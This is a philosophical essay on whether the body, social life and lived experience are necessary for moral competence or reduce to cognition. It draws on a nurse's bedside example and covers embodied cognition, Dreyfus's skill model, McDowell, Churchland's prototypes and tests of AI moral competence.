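# Body, social life and lived experience in moral competence, and whether they reduce to cognition

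## What moral competence is, and what reducing its conditions to cognition would mean

Moral competence is the ability to judge and act acceptably for the reasons that make a judgement or action right. Adult humans have it to varying degrees, and philosophers disagree about what else could have it. One group holds that it depends on having a body, living among others and undergoing experience. Its members mostly work in three overlapping traditions: embodied cognitive science, which studies how the body beyond the brain shapes thinking; enactivism, which treats mind as a living being's activity in its world rather than the building of inner models of that world; and phenomenology, the philosophical study of lived experience. Their critics agree that people become moral through their bodies, social lives and feelings, but argue that these supply only information and ways of processing it,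 which a very different kind of being might get elsewhere. The disagreement matters partly because, to the extent that ethics is a cognitive pursuit, a superintelligence (an intellect far beyond the best human minds in practically every field) could do it better than people can, as Bostrom (2003) argued in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

Suppose a nurse on an evening round asks a patient how he is. He says he is fine, but he answers a little too quickly, one hand is tight on the bed rail, and he keeps looking at the consent form for tomorrow's operation. The nurse sees that he is frightened. Two other patients are waiting for their tablets, but neither needs them urgently. She pulls up a chair, makes small talk, and stays for twenty minutes. The next morning, when the ward sister asks why the tablets were late, the nurse explains, and she apologises to the two patients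 who waited.

### Five abilities in one act

The nurse had to do several things right, and any of them can fail without the others. She had to notice the patient's fear by picking out his grip and his glance from everything else in the room. She had to judge that staying was right, given the tablets. She also had to understand why it was right. Moral understanding is a grasp of why something is right or wrong, not only that it is. She showed it by not making the patient admit that he was afraid, and she would have shown it too by leaving a patient who wanted to be alone. Then she had to be moved to act. A colleague at the end of a double shift might notice, judge and understand as she did and still walk on. Finally, she answered for what she had done by giving her reasons to someone entitled to ask and making amends to the people who were worse off because she stayed.

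Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, also divide the ability into five parts, but different ones: identifying the morally relevant features of a situation, weighting them, saying why they matter, combining them into an overall judgement, and recognising when more information is needed. Identifying features is noticing. Weighting and combining both belong to judging, and saying why features matter is at least evidence of understanding. Recognising gaps is a useful addition (the nurse, for example, might ask whether anyone is coming to see him before the operation). The list leaves out being moved and answering for one's conduct because Kilov and colleagues wanted to compare language models with people on written cases, and responding to a written case doesn't require anyone to act. Their results support treating noticing as a separate ability. No model did worse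 than people at noticing in tidier published cases, but several models from 2024 and early 2025 did worse when the relevant features were scattered among irrelevant ones.

### Performance and competence

The hospital might also have a monitor that summons a volunteer to sit with anyone whose heart rate stays above 100 beats a minute. If it summons one to the same bedside that evening, its moral performance matches the nurse's, because performance means producing acceptable judgements or actions, whatever produces them. Competence requires producing them on the basis of the considerations that make them right, and the monitor has no access to those. Joshua May, a philosopher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, worked with Google DeepMind researchers on a paper about testing AI systems for moral competence. He described the difference to the UAB Reporter (2026) by saying, "You can perform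 well but not understand."

The difference shows when the case changes. If pulse decides who gets a volunteer, a patient with a fever and no worries gets one, while a terrified patient whose heart tablets keep his pulse at 70 does not. May and his co-authors therefore want tests that vary both morally relevant and morally irrelevant features. Deceiving one's spouse is usually wrong, but it is usually acceptable when the reason is a surprise party. Whether it happens on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. Similarly, the nurse should act differently if the patient is no longer afraid, but not if only the colour of his blanket changes.

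Even a good record across many cases does not prove moral competence. Kilov and colleagues point out that a system that perfectly predicted how people answer mathematical questions would also reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller, and nobody would call it mathematically competent. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) discusses the related "facsimile problem": nothing in the design of a language model guarantees that the process behind its moral outputs resembles the reasoning those outputs appear to express. Kilov and colleagues first define moral competence more loosely, as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles, which the monitor might sometimes do. Embodied theorists and their critics disagree about the stricter sense, since both can accept that a device without a body sometimes produces the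 right action.

### Where body, company and experience are supposed to come in

Embodiment means having a body whose form, condition and needs shape what one perceives, feels and does. Defenders of its role in moral competence connect it chiefly with noticing and being moved. The nurse, through practice, notices the tight grip before putting anything into words. A being that can itself come to harm also has some basis for caring about harm to others, a concern that enactivists trace to an organism's stake in its own survival. Some extend the claim to judging. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition*, Lawrence Shapiro and Shannon Spaulding describe embodied moral cognition as the view that many moral judgements stem from bodily, emotional states rather than from abstract reasoning.

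Social embedding means having relationships and taking part in shared practices through which one learns norms and answers for one's conduct. It may also help with noticing, because people learn to read faces by dealing with one another, but the stronger claims are about understanding and answering. The nurse learned what a patient may expect of her from people who corrected her, and she could hardly answer for the late tablets if there were nobody to ask her about them.

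Another proposed condition is lived experience. The nurse has been afraid herself. On one view, someone who had never felt fear could know that it was bad for the patient to lie there alone and afraid without understanding why, and perhaps could not be moved in the right way either. Philosophers of mind distinguish two senses of "conscious". A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, and access-conscious if the information in it is available to reasoning, memory and the control of action. Access consciousness is already close to being a cognitive property, meaning one that a system has because of the information it carries and how it processes it. Phenomenal consciousness is a much harder problem for the critics.

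### Causes and constituents

"Depends on" can mean two things. The nurse may be good at noticing fear because she spent a month in hospital at nineteen. If she or someone else could have gained the same ability another way, such as through years of good teaching, it depends on the illness only causally. A competence depends constitutively on a factor when that factor is part of what the competence is, so that nothing could have the competence without it. For example, a marriage depends constitutively on there being spouses, but only causally on the party where they met.

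Shapiro and Spaulding, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, use a scone to distinguish constituents from causes. Baking powder is part of the scone and also makes it rise, whereas the hot oven makes it rise without being part of it. But a constituent of one scone need not be in every scone, since a baker can use soda and buttermilk instead of baking powder. Similarly, concluding that a being without a body, or without feeling, could not be morally competent at all would require showing that the body or feeling is part of every possible case of moral competence, not just some. Definitions of embodied cognition do not always separate constituents from causes. An earlier entry in the same encyclopedia, *Embodied cognition* (2011), counts cognition as embodied when the body beyond the brain plays "a significant causal or physically constitutive role".

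In *Artificial Bodies and the Promise of Abstraction*, Peter Wolfendale (2021), a philosopher sympathetic to artificial minds, thinks that writers on embodiment regularly treat one relation as the other. He separates claims about how the human mind works from claims about any possible mind, and conditions that enable an ability from constraints on the form it can take. People locate a sound with shortcuts tuned to the distance between their ears, but it does not follow that all thinking consists of such shortcuts. His preferred example is Smale's theorem, which implies that one can turn a sphere inside out without creasing it, provided the surface may pass through itself. No physical ball can do this, and when the proof appeared nobody could picture how it would go. Several mathematicians, including Bernard Morin, who was blind, eventually worked out a way together, so thinkers with different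 senses had the same object in mind.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to morals. Mathematicians can use proofs to check that they are discussing the same sphere, but there is no comparable way to check whether the nurse and a being that has never been afraid mean the same thing by "his fear". A defender of lived experience will say that they do not.

### Four ways of restating a factor as cognition

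A cognitive reinterpretation restates the contribution of a bodily, social or felt factor as a cognitive property. The proposals differ considerably in how much of the embodied view they retain.

The most familiar one rests on functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its function, meaning what causes it, what it causes, and how it interacts with other states. Suppose the nurse's stomach tightens when she sees the patient's hand. A functionalist will describe the tightening as a quick signal that something is wrong, strong enough to interrupt the round and keep her attention on him. Anything that does the same job will serve, whatever it is made of, which philosophers call multiple realisability. In *Meta-ethics and AI*, Lu (2026) treats moral capacities in general this way. Lu defines three of them by their functions (reasoning to moral principles, intending to do what is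 right, and revising one's own moral framework) and argues that a future AI system could count as having an ethics of its own because it had them, without assuming human-like consciousness. Lu leaves open whether a moral agent in the full sense, one that can act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it does, needs consciousness or a body.

Another proposal locates embodiment in the brain. Gallagher (2023), in *Embodied and Enactive Approaches to Cognition*, describes Alvin Goldman's theory that cognition is embodied when the brain uses body-formatted representations, which are non-verbal codes that represent the state of one's own body from the inside. The nurse might register the patient's grip in the same code that she uses for tension in her own hand. Nothing outside the skull needs to take part. Gallagher, an enactivist, finds this strikingly disembodied, since a brain kept alive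 in a vat with the right stimulation could apparently do the same. Goldman adds that the vat brain's states would differ in content, because content depends partly on what the states causally interact with. He also admits that it is unclear what a "format" is.

Feelings and reproaches can also serve as learning signals. As a student, the nurse once took a patient's "fine" at face value, found the patient in tears an hour later, and felt dreadful. The feeling marked an error, and she has read faces more carefully since. Some evidence supports this role for feelings. Shapiro and Spaulding report that brain areas associated with fear, anger and disgust take part in complex learning and inference, and that some people with impaired moral decision-making, including psychopaths, have other learning deficits too. Embodied theorists take this to confirm that bodily cues shape all thought, while moral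 rationalists such as May interpret the same findings differently. If a feeling matters only as a signal to learn from, moral competence depends on it causally, and a different signal could in principle have taught the same lesson.

The remaining proposal is that the cognitive system can include parts of the world outside the head. Andy Clark and David Chalmers introduced this idea, the extended mind, in 1998 with the example of two people going to the Museum of Modern Art. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argued for parity, meaning that a part of the world belongs to the cognitive process if it does something we would unhesitatingly call cognitive had it happened in the head. On this view, Otto's notebook is part of his memory, and a line on the nurse's handover sheet ("anxious,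 wife died on this ward") could be part of hers. Under a "wide" reinterpretation of this sort, moral competence can include notes, hands and perhaps colleagues, and the whole can still be described as information processing.

Shapiro has pointed out a problem for anyone who hoped to defend the body's importance this way. The notebook counts as part of the system only because of its computational role, and anything else with that role would do equally well. Bodies would count for the same reason and be just as replaceable, whereas embodied cognitive science began from the idea that bodies as such matter.

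### The substitution test

There is a simple way to find out whether a reinterpretation succeeds. Keep the information and the processing fixed, take the factor away, and see whether any competence goes with it. Probability theory has a counterpart called screening off. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but to someone who already knows the air pressure the barometer reading adds nothing. Write C for competence, I for the information and processing, and F for the factor. Then I screens off F from C when

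P(C | I, F) = P(C | I)

or in words, when the chance of finding competence in someone with the right information and processing stays the same after one learns that the factor is present as well.

In a hypothetical group of 200 carers, half have the factor, which here is having been a frightened patient. Some carers in each half have the information, meaning that they can read the signs of fear and know what helps.

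| Former patient? | Has the information? | Carers | Competent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 80 | 72 |
| Yes | No | 20 | 4 |
| No | Yes | 40 | 36 |
| No | No | 60 | 12 |

Among carers, 76 per cent of former patients are competent, against 48 per cent of the rest. This difference disappears when we compare carers who have the same information. Of those who have the information, 90 per cent are competent whether or not they have been patients, and of those who lack it, 20 per cent are. Having been a patient helps because of what people learn from it, and those who learned it some other way do just as well. These figures give the critic a decent case that moral competence depends on lived experience only causally.

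Now let F be the capacity to feel fear at all. Suppose that 30 of the 200 carers lack this capacity and that none of those 30 has the information. All 120 carers with the information can then feel fear, so P(C | I, F) and P(C | I) are both 108 out of 120, or 0.9. The equation holds again, but trivially, because adding F to the condition picks out the same 120 people. We would want the rate of competence among carers who have the information but cannot feel fear, and there are no such carers.

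Two explanations fit these numbers equally well. Fearless people may never have picked up the information, in which case a patient teacher could give it to them. Or being able to feel fear may be part of grasping what the man in the bed is going through. F would then be part of I, and knowing F would not improve a prediction that already used I, even though F contributed to the outcome. The difficulty is worse when the factor is having a living body, because every human carer has one.

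A real or well-described case of someone who has the information (I) without the factor (F) would help, but the two sides might still judge it differently. An examiner can observe only judgements, explanations and actions. If a fearless carer got all of these right, a critic would call her competent, while a defender of lived experience could insist that she performs well but lacks understanding. An unequal result would not settle the dispute either. If carers with both I and F did better than carers with I alone, the critic could reply that F had supplied information the examiner left out of I.

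### Coupling and constitution

Embodied theorists often argue for the constitutive claim from close interaction. As the nurse speaks more quietly the patient's breathing slows, and as it slows she speaks more quietly still. In dynamical systems theory two things are coupled when the equation for how each one changes contains a term for the other:

dx/dt = f(x, y) and dy/dt = g(x, y)

with x for the state of the nurse, say, and y for that of the patient. It is natural to describe the pair as a single system, and tempting to go on to say that what happens in the patient is a constituent of the nurse's skill.

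Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, call this last step the coupling-constitution fallacy. They open with a parody in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. In a more sober example, they note that the neurons leading into a muscle are coupled to it and release chemicals that make it contract, but are not part of the muscle. They argue that embodied and extended theorists lack a "mark of the cognitive", an account of what makes a process cognitive. On their own account, cognition consists of certain kinds of causal process that involve non-derived content. A thought about a dog has non-derived content because its meaning does not depend on convention, as the meaning of the word "dog" does. They present it as an empirical finding, which could have been otherwise, that such processes occur in brains and do not extend into notebooks.

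Clark answers the parody with one of his own in *Coupling, Constitution, and the Cognitive Kind*. A single neuron in a monkey's visual cortex does not think either, yet nobody concludes that it lies outside the monkey's cognitive system. Clark argues that the right sort of coupling can make a thing part of a thinking system even if the thing itself does not think. Similarly, even if every moral agent must be able to reason about the good of others, it would be absurd to require this of each of the agent's parts. Shapiro and Spaulding add that defenders of the extended mind do not count just any causal link. The scratch of a pencil is not part of the writing system because it accompanies writing without feeding back into it, but the marks on the page are part of the system because the writer reads and responds to them.

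That seems to answer the objection about the pencil, but it does less to settle when an object coupled to a person becomes part of them rather than a tool they use. Robert Rupert, another critic of the extended mind, observes that an axe does not become part of the person who fells a tree with it, and he thinks Otto's notebook is likewise only a tool.

Gallagher challenges the distinction between cause and constituent itself. Philosophers of science who study mechanisms usually hold that parts constitute a whole at a given time, while causes come before their effects. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* (Miłkowski, Clowes and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of scissors, whose cutting is explained by two blades, a screw, and the way the edges slide together. The philosopher Carl Craver proposed a test of mutual manipulability to decide what belongs to a mechanism. A component belongs if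 one can change the behaviour of the whole by intervening on the component, and change the behaviour of the component by intervening on the whole. But intervening on one thing to change another is causal, so the test for constitution relies on causation. One repair is to treat the whole as something that takes time, so that an early event in a part can affect a later stage of the whole. Gallagher welcomes this repair and builds on it. Enactivists hold that when brain, body and surroundings act on one another in continuous loops, and the whole in turn alters how its parts work, the cognitive process consists of those causal relations. If so, inferring constitution from coupling is no longer a fallacy, at least for couplings of this kind.

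Gallagher himself describes this as a redefinition, and it works for the cases it covers. The twenty minutes at the bedside may well be a process with two people in it. But being a constituent of that process does not make something necessary for all moral competence, just as baking powder can be a constituent of this scone without being necessary for all scones. To show that moral competence requires such loops, an enactivist has to argue separately that no other arrangement would amount to the same competence. The charge of fallacy does not apply to that argument, so a critic has to answer it on its merits.

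### How far "cognitive" can stretch

Critics can also make the reduction succeed too easily, by counting anything that carries or transforms information as cognitive. The nurse's racing pulse carries information about danger, her memory of her own fear carries information about fear, and the ward sister's reproach carries information about norms. Under this definition every factor is cognitive from the start, so the claim that they all reduce to cognition is empty. Adams and Aizawa make a similar complaint against Clark. DVD players, radios and digital cameras all process information, but they do it differently from one another and from the brain, so a science of brains together with their tools would have to cover what they call a "genuine motley". They add that finding one framework to describe both brain and notebook is no great achievement, because physics already provides one.

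A cognitive reinterpretation of a factor such as the body is worth testing if it specifies the information and processing in advance, without mentioning the factor, and implies that anything with them will have the competence. "A fast signal of someone else's distress that outranks the task in hand" meets this condition, and an engineer could build a system with such a signal and find out what it gets wrong. "Whatever her body contributes" fails because it mentions the body and specifies no information or processing. Embodied theorists must be equally specific. If a brain code for bodily states is enough to make a thinker embodied, as on Goldman's theory, then most critics can agree that moral competence requires embodiment without changing their view.

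Miłkowski and colleagues see little point in arguing over which factor is most essential. They regard the embodied, enactive and extended approaches as research traditions that suggest where to look, and they point out that a mechanism is always a mechanism of a particular phenomenon. This is a reason to explain the five abilities in the ward example separately, since the parts that explain how the nurse spots a tight grip on a bed rail need not be the ones that explain how she answers for the late tablets.

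## Moral skill learned through practice

An experienced nurse can see that a patient is frightened without going through a checklist, and she could not easily write one that would replace a new colleague's years on the ward. The brothers Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, a philosopher and an engineer at Berkeley, thought that most good conduct is like this. In *Towards a phenomenology of ethical expertise* (1991), they complained that moral philosophers study judgements and their justification but neglect what people do all day, such as changing the subject when someone looks embarrassed. They treated this everyday "coping" as a skill that people acquire by acting, making mistakes and caring about those mistakes. If they are right, someone who has all the relevant information but has never learned in this way may still lack part of moral competence.

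### From novice to expert

Their model of skill has five stages, which they illustrate with driving and chess.

| Stage | What the learner goes by | Driver | Chess player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Strict rules about features anyone can recognise | Changes gear at a set speed | Exchanges pieces whenever the captured ones are worth more |
| Advanced beginner | Maxims about things one learns to recognise from examples | Shifts up when the engine sounds as if it is racing | Attacks a weakened king's side |
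| Competent | A plan, chosen deliberately | Works out on a curved exit that he is going too fast, then chooses how to slow down | Decides to attack the king and ignores losses that don't affect the attack |
| Proficient | An immediate sense of what matters, then thought about what to do | Senses on a wet bend that he is going too fast, then chooses how to slow down | Sees at once that he should attack, then calculates how |
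| Expert | An immediate sense of what to do | Finds his foot lifting off the accelerator | Plays a strong move within five to ten seconds |

A novice who follows strict rules soon meets situations they don't fit. A driver stalls a loaded car on a hill, and a chess beginner who counts pieces falls for every sacrifice. Maxims help, but with experience the learner notices more than he can handle. The competent performer copes by choosing a plan and attending only to what bears on it. No rule tells him which plan to choose. The choice is his own, and he feels relief when he gets safely around a bend or a sinking feeling when he makes a mistake. According to Dreyfus and Dreyfus, these feelings drive the rest of the learning. After enough plans have ended well or badly, he sees a situation in a particular way without having to choose how. Later he learns to distinguish more kinds of situation,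 until recognizing each kind immediately prompts a response.

The Dreyfus brothers describe an experiment with Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, as evidence that experts do not have to calculate. Kaplan had to add up numbers, which he heard as beeps at about one a second, while playing at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master. He more than held his own over a series of games. The result suggests that strong chess needs little conscious analysis, though a single player is weak evidence. It does not show how much unconscious processing was going on, and a critic will say there was a great deal.

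### Outgrowing "never lie"

Dreyfus and Dreyfus argue that insofar as ethical conduct is a kind of expertise, it should develop as other expertise does. Their example, which they admit is greatly oversimplified, is a child who has learned never to lie. In a case borrowed from Kant, a killer comes to the door and asks where the child's friend is, and the child tells him. After the friend's death, the child feels regret and guilt, and begins to see that the rule depends on context, just as a driver's rule about changing gear at ten miles an hour does. The child then tries a maxim, perhaps that one may lie when the truth might get someone seriously hurt, but in some situations this also leads to regret. With enough experience, the child learns to lie or tell the truth as the situation requires, without consulting the rule or the maxim.

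This works only if the learner can see the same similarities between situations that ethical experts see, and feels appropriate satisfaction or regret at how things turn out. A driver who enjoyed skidding would never become a good ordinary driver, though he might do well as a stunt driver. Similarly, a child who was simply pleased to have helped the man at the door would learn the wrong lesson from the same events. The model therefore involves both emotion and social life, since the learner has to feel the kind of regret that the community finds appropriate.

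The brothers used their model to take sides in a dispute about moral maturity. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg had ranked people's moral reasoning on a scale that runs from avoiding punishment, through conforming to one's society, to deciding by universal principles. One of his test stories asks whether a man named Heinz should steal a drug he cannot afford to save his wife's life. High scorers tended to say yes, reasoning that the right to life is more basic than the right to property. A girl called Amy, whose answers Carol Gilligan analysed in her book *In a Different Voice*, thought about how the couple would go on needing each other, and trusted that talking to the druggist would lead to a solution. Such answers seem immature by Kohlberg's scale, on which men generally scored higher than women. Gilligan blamed a male bias in the data behind the scale. She distinguished a perspective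 of justice from one of care, without tying either strictly to one sex.

Dreyfus and Dreyfus argue that if ethical skill develops as chess skill does, someone who steps back from a familiar situation to find a principle is acting like a merely competent player, while Amy, who stays involved, is closer to the expert. They criticise Gilligan for looking for the principle behind Amy's answer, because they think an expert response has none.

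Dreyfus and Dreyfus expect two experts with different histories to respond differently even to identical situations. This is hard to accept where several people have claims. Chess players can differ in this way without wronging anyone, but if one nurse gives a frightened patient twenty minutes and another gives an equally frightened patient none, the second patient can ask why, and "it struck me differently" is a poor answer. Dreyfus and Dreyfus partly concede this. They say that people need universal principles to justify what they do as right, and that demands for fairness require a source of justification that the skill model does not provide. The model therefore explains how people notice and judge much better than how they answer for what they have done.

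The Dreyfus model of expertise leaves room for deliberation. An expert who feels torn between two responses will wait, if she can, and look for more information until one of them seems clearly right. Even when she feels sure, she may reconsider how she came to see the situation that way, or listen to someone who sees it differently. Dreyfus and Dreyfus contrast this involved deliberation with detached deliberation, which they reserve for cases unlike anything the expert has met, such as deciding who may stay in an overloaded lifeboat. In those cases she must fall back on principles, and they expect her to do worse. White, in *Hubert Dreyfus*, considers whether the model's emphasis on absorbed action also leaves out the expert who sets out to improve. He thinks the model can include her, because people extend what they can do fluently by deliberately practising new things.

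### Why the rules run out

In *Virtue and Reason*, John McDowell (1979) reached a similar view of rules by thinking about reason. He describes virtue as a reliable sensitivity to what situations require, something like a capacity to perceive. In one of his examples, a person misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend in trouble. Other facts might have moved her, but she saw the friend's trouble as the one to act on. McDowell denies that anyone could write this sensitivity down as a set of rules. However subtle the rules, their author would meet cases where applying them mechanically seemed wrong to her, even though she had not changed her mind.

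McDowell supports this with Wittgenstein's argument about following a rule. A pupil who has learned to add 2 writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1000, then continues with 1004 and 1008, sure that he is doing the same as before. Neither the pupil's earlier answers nor his saying "I'm adding 2 each time" ruled this out. McDowell concludes that people follow a rule in the same way because they share interests, feelings and a sense of what resembles what, not because they have a formula in their heads. He calls what they share the "whirl of organism", a phrase from Stanley Cavell. He applies the same idea to moral teaching. A child gets a few examples with some talk about them, and goes on to new cases. This would be even harder to explain if the child had to extract a hidden formula from so little.

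The argument supports embodied theorists more than the example of driving lessons does, because it makes shared human responses part of what it is to apply a concept correctly. However, it applies to adding 2 as much as to kindness, and a pocket calculator adds 2 without sharing anyone's interests or feelings. McDowell could say that the calculator counts as adding only because people who share the background use it that way. That may be right, but then machines lack the same thing in arithmetic as in ethics, and few people think the lack matters in arithmetic. The failure of codes is also compatible with more modest principles. For example, the fact that an act is a lie might always count against it, even when lying is right.

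### Varela, and three objections to Dreyfus

Francisco Varela, a neurobiologist and a founder of enactivism, took the idea of ethical expertise from Hubert Dreyfus. In *Ethical Know-How*, Varela treats ethics as the long project of becoming a sage rather than as a system of universal rules. He draws on Confucian and Buddhist traditions to explain how people do this. In *An Adventure in Ethics*, a lecture on the book, Gallagher (2024) argues that Varela improves on three weak points in Dreyfus's account.

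One weakness of these accounts is how they treat deliberation. Aristotle's practical wisdom, or *phronesis*, includes thinking about what one ought to do as well as simply seeing it, and Gallagher complains that Dreyfus kept only the seeing. This is a little unfair to the 1991 paper, which gives a careful account of involved deliberation but says almost nothing about the thinking that goes into making good rules and institutions. Varela only partly fills this gap. Drawing on the Confucian thinker Mencius, he replaces Dreyfus's absorbed and supposedly mindless expert with a mindful one, who attends to the situation and to her own dispositions, extends what she knows to new cases by analogy, and stays alert instead of reacting automatically. He also grants that every society needs rules, which wise people can set aside when a situation demands it, but he does not explain how anyone is to arrive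 at those rules. Gallagher suggests that deliberating is itself a skill, which includes knowing when to do it and with whom.

Gallagher also objects that Dreyfus never explains how other people make someone an expert, beyond mentioning apprenticeship. Varela says an ethical expert is simply a full participant in a community, but he calls socialisation too deep a subject for his short lectures. Neither Dreyfus nor Varela gives the needed explanation of how communities form moral habits.

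The remaining objection is that Dreyfus has no concept of the good. Aristotle distinguished practical wisdom from cleverness, which a skilled criminal can also have. Dreyfus did not seem to recognise this distinction when he and Gallagher shared a panel in Oslo. Varela answers the objection by adopting the Buddhist idea that the self is a shifting pattern rather than a fixed thing, and that compassion arises as people stop clinging to it. The good is then the relief of suffering. Gallagher concedes that this comes from outside enactivism. The philosopher Daniel Hutto objects that enactivism describes how living beings act without prescribing how they should. Gallagher adds that Varela's ethics might fit cognitivist theories of mind equally well. If so, the most distinctively moral part of the account does not depend on the claim that skill is embodied.

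### Judgement without a stated rule

In *Rules* (2015), Paul Churchland agrees with the Dreyfus brothers that moral skill is not rule-following. Chimpanzees punish a juvenile that steals food from an infant, though they have no language in which to state a rule. Aunt Betty, a relative of Churchland's, still comforted crying children and shared out pastries fairly after a stroke destroyed her capacity for language. A basketball player who had memorised 10,000 rules could never find the right one in time.

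He differs from them over what experts have instead. In a network of neurons, he says, each state of the world produces a pattern of activity across many cells, much as each image on a television is a pattern of brightness across its pixels. Each possible pattern can be thought of as a point in a space. Training adjusts the connections between cells until similar situations produce neighbouring points, clustered around typical examples, or prototypes. People judge a new situation by assimilating it to the nearest prototype. Those who disagree about abortion, for example, try to get each other to see an early fetus as a "mindless clutch of cells" or as a "defenceless person".

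A toy example with three features shows how this could work. Suppose an adult who has outgrown "never lie" registers, on a scale from 0 to 1, the harm the truth would do (h), what the speaker would gain by lying (g), and the strength of the hearer's claim to the truth (c). Experience has left her with two prototypes:

betrayal = (0.1, 0.9, 0.8) and protective lie = (0.9, 0.1, 0.2)

The distance from a case to a prototype is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between them on each dimension. She lies only if the case is nearer to the "protective lie" prototype.

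| Case | (h, g, c) | Distance to betrayal | Distance to protective lie | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A killer asks where her friend is | (1, 0, 0) | 1.50 | 0.24 | Lie |
| A frightened patient asks if his operation is risky, and it is | (0.6, 0.3, 1) | 0.81 | 0.88 | Tell the truth |
| He asks if the man in the next bed, who died in the night, has gone home | (0.6, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.98 | 0.36 | Lie |

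The risky operation's distance from betrayal is about 0.81, the square root of the summed squared differences (0.25 + 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.65). The child's maxim about harm could not distinguish the two hospital cases, because the truth would do equal harm in both. The adult distinguishes them without having any rule in mind, but she is still processing information.

An observer could work out a rule for her, though. By algebra, "protective lie" is nearer exactly when 4h + 1.5 is greater than 4g + 3c. Two prototypes and this measure of distance will always yield a formula like this. With thousands of features and many prototypes, nobody could state the formula in usable words, so a skill might have a code in principle that no one could teach or follow. McDowell would point out that someone had to decide that the patient's fright counts as 0.6 and his claim as 1, and that choosing those numbers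 took most of the moral sensitivity. That is true of this toy example. A real network can learn which features to register, but it still needs examples that somebody has classified, or some other source of correction.

Neural networks help with McDowell's puzzle about teaching because they can generalize from examples to new cases without first inferring a formula. Their structure and earlier training already lead them to treat some things as alike. Engineers call this an inductive bias, and it plays the role McDowell gives to common human nature and shared forms of life. The two sides can still dispute whether anything without a human life could have the right bias.

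Andy Clark also accepts that much expertise rests on stored examples, but he thinks Churchland's picture leaves out too much. In *Word and Action*, Clark (2000) argues that moral thought depends on the interplay between this know-how and language, including rules and principles. Without words, the nurse could hardly have explained the late tablets to the ward sister. Churchland welcomed the correction in his reply, *Rules, Know-How, and the Future of Moral Cognition* (online 2020), which describes moral cognition as an interplay between wordless brain processes and a social world full of conversation. Aunt Betty's case shows that people can exercise a moral skill without words, but not that they could acquire all of it that way, since she had decades of conversation before she lost her language.

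### Regret as an error signal

Suppose the nurse does tell the patient that the man in the next bed has gone home. He later learns the truth. The two had become friends, he is hurt, and she regrets the lie. On the network account her regret is an error signal, a measure of how far a response fell from what it should have been, which changes the connections so that the next response will be better. In the toy example, the correction could move the betrayal prototype a fifth of the way towards this case:

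new prototype = old prototype + 0.2 × (case − old prototype) = (0.2, 0.78, 0.68)

Its distance from the case falls from 0.98 to 0.79. The protective lie is still nearer, at 0.36, and reversing the judgement would take five such corrections.

She would also learn the wrong lesson from them. Her prototypes were fine, but she had missed the friendship, which gave the patient a much stronger claim to the truth. If she had set that claim at 1, the numbers would have matched those for the risky operation, and she would not have lied. An error score alone shows that something went wrong, but not what. Her regret is about this man, his friend and what she said to him, so it directs her to what she overlooked. A critic can answer that an error signal need not be a single number, and that a better system would record who suffered and why.

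Regret can also be fitting when there is nothing to correct. The child might lie to the killer, who then goes to the wrong house and murders a neighbour. The child could not have foreseen this and should do the same again, yet we would be troubled if the child felt nothing about the neighbour. Regret also leads people to apologise, whereas an error signal has no further role once it has changed the system. The critic can expand the description to include a lasting concern for the victim and a push to make amends. But the reinterpretation then covers much more than learning, and it is less obvious that something could fill all those roles without feeling anything.

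### Chess programs and the missing scoreboard

The failure of rules does not show that moral skill needs a body, since a network without a body can have a skill without following stated rules. Embodied theorists need the further premise that only creatures who live and move as people do can recognise the likenesses experts respond to. Bergmann and Wagner (2020) defend a similar claim in *When Push Comes to Shove*, arguing that unreflective moral judgements are flexible because they grow out of what people have learned to do with their bodies in particular relationships. Part of their evidence comes from virtual-reality versions of a dilemma in which the only way to save five people from a runaway trolley is to push a large person off a footbridge into its path. Participants who answered a text prompt mostly chose to push. Participants in a second experiment had to act, by moving a joystick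 or shoving a mannequin, and their judgements varied with how much the action involved the body. Acting with the body therefore affects people's moral judgement, but the experiments do not show that it improves that judgement, and a critic can treat the feel of the shove as further information about the act.

Chess has become an awkward example for the Dreyfus brothers. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by following rules at enormous speed. Churchland explains that people cannot play that way because, with about 30 legal moves at each turn, looking two moves ahead for each side means examining 810,000 sequences, and looking four ahead means almost a trillion. Deep Blue's victory therefore showed that a machine could match human experts, but it did not contradict the brothers' description of how those experts play. AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017,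 is a harder case for them. It started with only the rules of the game and learned by playing against itself, and a trained network gives it an immediate estimate of which moves look promising before it searches further. That is quite close to how the brothers describe an expert. In chess, at least, practice with feedback can produce this sort of skill without a body or any known feeling.

Whether the same could happen in ethics depends partly on the feedback available. A game of chess ends in a win, a loss or a draw whatever the masters think, so a program's results can show that the masters were wrong. Dreyfus and Dreyfus say that success in ethics is doing what accepted ethical experts do and approve, a standard they call circular but not viciously so. Yet if every senior nurse on a ward believed that patients were better off not knowing their diagnosis, a trainee would learn to deceive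 them smoothly and to feel the satisfaction the ward considered appropriate. Patients who found out and were angry would provide some correction from outside the circle of experts, but those who never found out would provide none.

Ward's *Defending Ethical Naturalism* separates two tasks in Churchland's ethics: explaining how people come by their moral beliefs and explaining why some values are better than others. An account of prototypes and error signals does the first. A network trained on the senior nurses' approval would copy their mistake as faithfully as the trainee did. Neither can learn from a clear result like a win or loss in chess, so success at chess is weak evidence that a machine or a person could become a moral expert through practice alone.

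### Judges who stop practising

Courts are one place where a society can correct how it sees people. In *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress*, van Grunsven (2026) argues that they could do this less well if machines took over the judging. She uses "moral perception" to mean seeing others as people with rich inner lives who matter, and "progress" to mean getting better at it, as when a parent gradually learns to read an autistic child's gestures. A judge who meets a defendant face to face may notice something that the legal categories leave out. Automated systems work from quantifiable data, and a system trained on past rulings tends to repeat them in future cases. Human judges, by contrast, change their minds as they age, and younger judges with different views replace them.

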